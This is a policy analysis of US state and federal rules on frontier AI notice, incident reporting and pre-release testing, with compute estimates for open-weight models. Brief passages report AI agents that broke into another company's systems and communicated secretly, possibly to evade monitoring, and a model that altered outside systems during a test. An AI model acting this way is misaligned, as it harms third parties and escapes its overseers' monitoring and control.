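The states also require developers to report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovery, and New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

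Publishing weights is not an incident. The definitions in California and New York mention weights only in connection with unauthorized access, modification or theft that results in death or injury. The California committee's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm. If a thief stole a model's weights and posted them online, the developer might have nothing to report until someone was hurt or killed.

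The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model. Deception is the most likely to provide a warning before release because it requires no injury. It counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

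OpenAI's incident in July 2026 shows how narrow these categories are. The agents broke into another company's systems, but the break-in would count as harm from a catastrophic risk only if it caused mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident might count as deception if the agents' secret communication was a way of evading OpenAI's monitoring. A lawyer could argue either side, and a developer has a reason to choose the reading that requires no report.

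### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It follows the other two laws closely but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 |
| Public report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
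| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule set by the developer | Within 30 days after each quarter, or a schedule DIGIT accepts | At regular intervals |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation |

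National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says Illinois will at first require only disclosure statements and truthful statements about risk, starting in January 2027. It says the requirements for transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections, frameworks and audits start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same year for the frameworks and audits but says the whistleblower duties start in 2027.

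Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that an outside auditor will check each year whether the developer complied. The developer must publish a redacted summary of the audit and share the audit itself with the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). Audits could make the other filings more reliable. A developer's framework has to cover how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model, and an auditor could find that the developer published some weights without that review. The developer might then take more care with its next model. But the audit covers past conduct, and the report could arrive many months after the weights became public.

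The audits were also the most disputed part of the bill. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes the industry group TechNet's objection that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110–0. TechNet's objection would be serious if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe to publish. It is weaker if they only check whether a company followed its own framework, although a vague framework would make even that a matter of opinion.

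The summaries of internal-use risk are the only material Illinois collects that seems likely to mention a model before its release. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that large developers must send these summaries regularly to IEMA-OHS. As in California, their weakness is that their timing does not depend on the release date.

### Who can pass a warning on?

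A state office that learns of a dangerous model may want help from the federal government, which has intelligence agencies and better-equipped evaluators. California's SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to federal agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, and a separate provision requires Cal OES to restrict them to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". A federal evaluator might qualify, but SB 53 does not specify this, and a cautious official would probably not share the summary.

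In New York, DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates models. DIGIT may consider how serious an incident is and whether the risk continues, and it must consider telling the state's Attorney General. The reports stay exempt from New York's public records law after DIGIT passes them on.

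If the same developer files the same summary in both states, New York therefore has the clearer authority to alert the federal government, although its copy may arrive later. Narayan proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports securely. New York could do this without new legislation, but California might need to decide whether its law lets it share the summaries.

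No deadline applies to this sharing. If DIGIT took five days to read a summary and pass it on, CAISI would have five fewer days to act before publication.

### Can a state stop a release?

Neither SB 53 nor Article 44-B lets an official order a developer to delay a release. In both states the Attorney General can sue a large developer for monetary penalties over a missing or false report, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework. A developer that files everything on time may publish weights that it describes as dangerous in its own report, as long as its framework permits the release.

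Both laws leave other legal remedies in place, so an Attorney General could seek an injunction under a different statute. She would have to find one that applies and persuade a judge before the weights were released. If the transparency report appears on release day, she would not have time to file. New York has added lawyers for such work through a dedicated AI enforcement unit, which its Attorney General announced on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

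SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it requires little official reporting on its first year. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish annual reports with anonymized totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. By the same date, the Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. None of these reports has to cover how many developers filed their internal-use summaries on time, or how long before each release a transparency report appeared. Outsiders can compare the dates of public reports and releases on developers' websites, but they can't check the confidential filings.

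### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government also opposes the state laws. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq reports that the order seeks a single standard in place of "50 discordant State ones".

An executive order does not repeal a state law, so to displace these laws the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that overrides them, or a win in court. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that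 the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

California and New York can also each designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's rule. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from any developer that chose to follow the federal standard.

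## What does the federal pre-release review cover, and why were open weights left out?

The federal government does not require developers to give notice of a new AI model. Since 2026 it has offered a voluntary review, in which security agencies test models with advanced hacking abilities before release. In August 2026 officials reportedly told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt. Members of Congress have proposed making reviews compulsory, but no such proposal had become law by the start of December 2026.

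### How the review works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave several agencies 60 days to design the review. The text of the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
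3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The NSA measures a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. Such a test tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, because it could catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. However, developers cannot run the test on their own models because it is classified.

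The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor, that the order also does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", provides for giving developers their results only "as appropriate", and sets no deadline for the NSA to answer. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a remedy based on export controls on encryption, which gave companies a public number, the bit length of the key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

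The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although Executive Order 14110 had asked companies about both dangers.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gives the government access for two days still complies with the order. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The order counts back from the release to trusted partners, which can come before the public release, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose the NSA designates a model and gets access to it on 15 March, trusted partners receive it on 14 April, and the public receives it on 14 May. The government then has the model for 60 days before the public does.

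That sequence suits a hosted model, since the developer can open access to a few customers and then to everyone. An open-weight developer could also start with a hosted preview, or lend the weights to partners under contract, though any partner could leak them. If the developer publishes the weights without this stage, the order does not specify when the 30 days should begin. The sensible reading is that the 30 days would count back from publication, because publication releases the model to trusted partners along with everyone else.

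The order also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. If testers learned that an unreleased open-weight model could break into a common type of hospital software, they could report it to the clearinghouse, which could help get the software fixed before anyone could download the weights.

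### Is the review really voluntary?

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. A developer can therefore decline the review and publish its weights without violating the order.

Refusing may be risky in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the program is voluntary "in name only". Its main evidence is the June export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The government issued that order ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration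 had approved a broad release.

These events show that the government can influence a release without a licensing law, though they don't show that every company would give in. They also involved hosted models. With an open-weight model, officials would have to apply pressure before publication, so they would need to know the model was coming.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The federal model evaluator, CAISI, offers another route to advance warning. By May 2026 it had voluntary testing agreements with five US laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which CAISI's parent agency was to get access to each company's "major new models" before and after release.

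That wording is broader than the order in one respect, because it covers "major new models" without requiring them to pass a cyber benchmark first. It could also include an open-weight model from a company that has signed. But access could begin a month before release or only hours before, and laboratories without an agreement have not committed to giving access at all. The Congressional Research Service adds that the earlier agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

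The new order gave civilian testers a smaller role. The NSA decides which models qualify, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Outsiders are therefore less likely to learn whether CAISI saw a model before its release.

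### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. The White House discussed the framework with AI companies the next day. By 10 September, the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

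A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the purpose was to give officials a head start on new capabilities. Some of what officials learn could help US cyber operations, and they would want to keep that private anyway. This is a fair reason to classify test results but a weaker one to hide who has to take the test, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is covered may never submit it.

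### Which open-weight models are exempt?

Nearly everything known about the exemption comes from unnamed people who described the 4 August meeting to reporters. They agree that officials exempted open-weight models but differ on whose models were exempt.

Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the guidelines exempt open models made by US companies. He wrote that developers would be asked to submit only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also describes the exempt models as US companies' models.

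Bloomberg emphasized China, reporting that the White House told leading US companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing (published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

Other reports do not limit the exemption by country. In Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cited three people familiar with the policy and wrote that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, cites two sources for the same point and gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard based on Axios, says that the review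 covers only closed models and names open-model developers in the United States, China and France.

These accounts are compatible. If the review covers only closed US models, as Ramkumar reports, then it excludes every open-weight model, whether American or Chinese. None of the accounts describes any open-weight models that developers would have to submit. The reporters, or their sources, most likely stressed different consequences of one rule, but only the framework itself could confirm this.

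The exemption may not be permanent. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that other open-weight models that are exempt at first might have to undergo review later if their capabilities advance sharply. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials could presumably change the framework without a new order. But if they waited until an open-weight model had demonstrated such an advance, anyone might already be able to download it.

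The exemption can also treat two models from the same company differently. MacCarthy cites Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported rule, that plan alone would exempt the newer model from the review. Meta might not have had to submit Muse Spark 1.1 either, since Ramkumar's sources thought the rule would mainly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

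### Why exempt open weights?

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support US open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and become obsolete within 48 hours. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has defended open-weight models as good for AI's development and security. Nvidia publishes such models and sells the chips that run them.

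MacCarthy traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign opposed a different proposal, from some officials, to put export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign "overshot its mark", because a company can oppose a ban and still let the government test its models.

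AFP suggests that open weights were probably exempted to help the United States compete with China. Trump had told reporters the week before that he didn't want to restrict AI companies so much that "we come in second to China". The exemption helps American open-weight developers by letting them publish without waiting for the NSA, but it gives their Chinese competitors the same advantage, while closed American companies still face the delay.

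Critics have used competition with China to argue for the opposite policy. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. They warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, an objection that would apply even if open-weight models posed no danger.

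Another possible reason is that open-weight models are not yet as capable as the top US systems, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note. The British test of Kimi K3 found a wide gap in cyber abilities. This explains why officials might see little urgency, but it does not justify a blanket exemption. The NSA's benchmark already excludes models that are poor at hacking, so exempting all open-weight models affects only those good enough to pass it, which are the ones officials would most want to see.

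A better argument for the exemption relies on the lead time for policymaking that NTIA described. If the NSA finds that a closed model can break into a certain kind of system, it can start preparing for an open-weight model with the same ability. That warning would be useful, but officials would not learn from it which developer was about to publish the weights, or when.

### Is it pointless to test a model anyone can alter?

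MacCarthy reports a common argument that safety rules for open models are futile because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. Criminals will therefore not be using the version that officials approve. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though that alone doesn't prove the instructions would have worked. The reporter Tony Peng adds that a US ban would stop only law-abiding users, because people abroad would download the weights.

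MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling their abilities into another model. This is true, but a company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious fine-tuning and close the customer's account, which nobody can do to a person running an open model at home. His reply on enforcement is stronger. He argues that a US ban could bind the hosting sites and cloud companies most users depend on.

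The futility argument also assumes that the purpose of a test is to approve the safeguards. A test meant to give warning can measure what the model can do after someone removes them, and that result stays useful after publication. Suppose the NSA finds that an altered model can exploit a flaw in a widely used router. The manufacturer can fix the flaw even if nobody can stop the release. Testing a US developer's model before publication would give the manufacturer more time. If a foreign developer does not cooperate, US officials may be able to test its model only after its release.

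Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would benefit if its open-weight competitors had to follow the same rules, while Nvidia benefits from their exemption. MacCarthy, who doesn't sell a model, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the danger doesn't depend on whether a company publishes the weights. He also argues that the exemption weakens the US position in talks with China, which would have more reason to cooperate on reducing the risks if its developers had to pass a safety review to reach American customers.

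Some of the opposition to open weights has little to do with safety. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputes a claim by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI. It argues that recent events raised questions about smuggled chips and access to hosted models rather than about open weights. Even if Ball is right, his claim concerns industrial policy and would not help the NSA judge whether a particular model could shut down a hospital.

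### Proposals to make notice or testing compulsory

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. An ordinary open-weight release would not trigger that kind of incident-reporting duty.

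Jay Clayton, who leads the group, seems concerned about open models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports his warning that they can serve good or "nefarious" purposes once released. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees US brokers. Companies would have a significant say over safety reviews.

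Congress has several stronger proposals before it, along with a draft bill from Anthropic. Only some of them would produce warning before a release.

| Proposal | Which models | What it would require | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | Participation in Energy Department testing as a condition of deployment | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
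| American AI Security Act | Commerce would set the rules | NSA review before release, lasting 30 days with a possible 30 more | Introduced on 10 November, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations in the June draft | Transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in revenue | A shutdown mechanism, and incident reports within 15 days | In committee |
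| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Testing, public reports and outside evaluation | Private draft |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from deploying a model above the threshold unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing program. Publishing weights would presumably count as deployment, since it makes the model available to others. The bill sets no fixed waiting period before release, so the amount of warning would depend on how the department ran the program.

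The American AI Security Act comes closest to guaranteeing advance warning of an open-weight release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Those plans should reveal whether the developer intends to publish the weights, which the state laws do not require it to disclose. The NSA would examine chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats.

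To deploy a model, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. De Mooy favors a default of this kind because it stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely. With open weights, though, one missed deadline could leave the review unable to prevent the release.

The bill may also have the same gap as California's law for models that start as a hosted release. According to MeriTalk, the bill requires another review only after a substantial modification, so the NSA would need to ask about open weights during the first review.

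Gottheimer also introduced the China FIREWALL Act with Representative Nick LaLota. It would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill would reduce the government's own exposure but would not require anyone to announce a release.

The FRONTIER Act developed from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft as covering transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. Security testing could give officials some warning if it took place before release and they saw the results. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

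The bill's effect on state law is disputed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That could prevent New York from requiring earlier notice if a court treated such notice as a form of transparency. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

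The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system after an incident. Such an order would work only for hosted models, as would the shutdown mechanisms that Hochul is considering in New York. The bill would also exclude most new releases, because the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

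Anthropic's draft includes a spending test that could cover developers that give their models away and earn little from them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the framework behind the draft, the rules would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from the kind of arbitrary orders that the Center for American Progress fears. But Commerce would need to gather evidence and get a ruling before the weights were public, so it would depend on early notice even more than the NSA would.

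None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier-model safety rules, with some Republican support. But Trump can veto what they pass, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

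## Which open-weight models meet the thresholds?

Probably none of the leading open-weight models has reached 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the California, New York and Illinois laws begin to apply. Kimi K3 has probably passed 10^25, which DLA Piper gives as the European Union's threshold for stricter rules, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is just below it. These are estimates, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

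### How to estimate training compute

Outsiders usually start from two numbers that developers publish more often:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process each token. Many large open-weight models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which much of the model is small networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the abstract of Moonshot's *Kimi K3* technical report (2026), only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, because each token uses about 16 of 896 experts.

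The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another, so it slightly underestimates the total for very long documents.

Moonshot's previous large model shows how this works. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

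6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 3% of the US threshold.

The abstract of the K3 report does not give a token count, but the formula also works backwards. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would have needed this many tokens to reach 10^26:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 160 × 10^12

That is 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times the 15.5 trillion K2 used. Reaching 10^25 would have taken only 16 trillion. Moonshot had plenty of data for that, since it had also trained an intermediate model, K2.5, on about 15 trillion further tokens. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2 and K2.5 together, its total would be about 1.9 × 10^25, above the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the US one.

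### What reinforcement learning adds

After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 total.

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6, so reinforcement learning requires roughly 8 operations per active parameter per token. The number of tokens is harder to find. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary of the full document, reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers where the model can run code) for training and evaluation.

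If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, K3 would have generated about 5.1 trillion tokens, adding 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If each attempt ran to a million tokens, the most K3 can handle at once, the addition would be 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding that to the 1.9 × 10^25 above gives 6.2 × 10^25, still below the US threshold of 10^26. This is only a rough check, since some tasks need no sandbox and one sandbox could host several attempts. But Moonshot would have had to do an extraordinary amount of reinforcement learning to pass the threshold.

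The newsletter also says that Moonshot trained nine specialist "teacher" models and combined their abilities in the single model it released. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer must count the computation for such teachers toward the released model's total, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to leave it out.

Updates can also push a model over the threshold. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model with the same total and active parameter counts as K3. If Moonshot made it by training K3 further, SB 53 would count the compute from both rounds of training. A series of modest updates could eventually bring the total past 10^26 operations, even if no single update came close.

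### Estimates for leading models

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and marks the figure "Likely". Epoch's table has no figure for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Artificial Analysis gives the active parameter count of its successor, GLM-5.3. The table below shows how many training tokens it would take to reach each threshold, based on that count and on those of the other models. It includes a smaller open-weight Qwen model instead of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, because Epoch lists Qwen3.7-Max as available only through an API.

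| Model | Active parameters | Compute estimate | Tokens needed for 10^25 | Tokens needed for 10^26 | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24, from the formula | 52 trillion | 521 trillion | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | About 1 to 6 × 10^25, from the assumptions above | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | Probably | Very unlikely |
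| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24, from Epoch AI | 34 trillion | 340 trillion | Borderline | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | Bound only | 42 trillion | 417 trillion | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | Bound only | 40 trillion | 397 trillion | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 6 billion | Bound only | 278 trillion | 2,778 trillion | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
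| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Well under 120 billion | Bound only | More than 14 trillion | More than 139 trillion | Probably not | Very unlikely |

The token counts exclude reinforcement learning, and including it would lower them. The bound for gpt-oss-120b is loose because it is calculated as if all of the model's roughly 120 billion parameters were active. The model is a mixture of experts, so the real token requirement is several times higher.

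Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute is 3% below the EU threshold. If that estimate excludes reinforcement learning, about 0.8 trillion tokens of it would have put the model over the threshold.

Officials would have trouble checking these numbers without the developer's help. Once the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, but the files do not show how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Hosted models are even harder to check because outsiders may not know the parameter count either. In its list of models above 10^25, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the US threshold.

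The US threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Its central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, the conservative scenario has 10 models and the aggressive one has 80. These projections count hosted and open-weight models together.

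Chinese open-weight developers may take longer to reach the compute threshold because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says the laboratories talk about this shortage "all the time". He says it also makes publishing weights more attractive, since outside companies can then run the model on their own machines.

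That could change within one or two model generations. A model with 300 billion active parameters, about three times as many as K3, would reach 10^26 FLOP if it were trained on 56 trillion tokens. By the formula, Epoch's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute already implies about 33 trillion tokens.

### Who passes the revenue test?

Even above 10^26, a developer that does not pass the $500 million revenue test avoids the heavier state duties. Using SB 53 as the example:

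| Developer | What it owes California |
|---|---|
| Model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | A full transparency report with risk assessments, a safety framework, confidential summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports, with fines for violations |
| Model above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | A basic transparency report and incident reports, with no fines |
| Model at or below 10^26, any revenue | None of these |

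Moonshot seems to be in the bottom row, and its revenue would also keep it out of the top row. Cobo's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 Model Sparks US AI Industry Anxiety and Regulatory Debate* (2026) puts the company's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in July 2026, up from $200 million. Cobo sells digital wallets and its newsroom is a weak source, so this estimate is rough. Annual recurring revenue projects current subscription income over a year, so $300 million means about $25 million a month. If Moonshot earned no more than that in any month through June, it made at most $150 million in the first half of 2026. To pass $500 million for the year, it would need to average at least $58 million a month in the second half, more than twice its July rate.

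Alibaba and Xiaomi are far above the $500 million revenue threshold even if they give their models away, because the test counts all of a company's revenue, including sales of phones or online shopping services. OpenAI is also well above it. Revenue doesn't change the result for the models in the table, because they fail the compute test.

A developer in Moonshot's financial position could publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without having to file a confidential summary of internal-use risk. That summary is the only routine filing that might have reached the state before release.

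A revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, and many dangerous models will come from companies that can afford it. But the test works poorly for open-weight developers, because giving a model away brings in less money than selling access to it. The research-spending test in the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would work better for them and capture more of what makes a developer capable. Epoch AI found that final training runs take up only a minority of research computing at OpenAI, Z.ai and the Chinese developer MiniMax. Experiments account for part of the rest, and what a company learns from them can improve a model without adding to the model's official compute total.

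### Why less compute can produce a more capable model

Better training methods are the main reason. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek V3 was the best open-weight base model of its time, yet it took a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Epoch estimates that development costs generally fall threefold each year. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls at that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. The compute needed would fall from the US threshold to the EU one in a little over two years.

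Moonshot reports a similar gain, with K3's design and training making it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP used to train K3 would achieve as much as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the older methods. Older models can also have used more training compute than much better new ones. Epoch gives a figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4, from January 2024, which is above the EU threshold, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released more than two years later, falls just below it.

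The threshold also excludes computation after training. A reasoning model can spend much longer on a hard problem, trying several approaches before it answers, which can improve the result without changing the weights. Someone who downloads a model can decide how much computing power to give it.

Compute is still somewhat informative about capability. Epoch's 2025 report calls it a useful proxy, citing the link between training compute and benchmark scores. Moonshot's own report says K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the lag can be short in areas that worry governments. An October 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A threshold that excludes open-weight models for years would miss abilities that had concerned officials in hosted models only months earlier.

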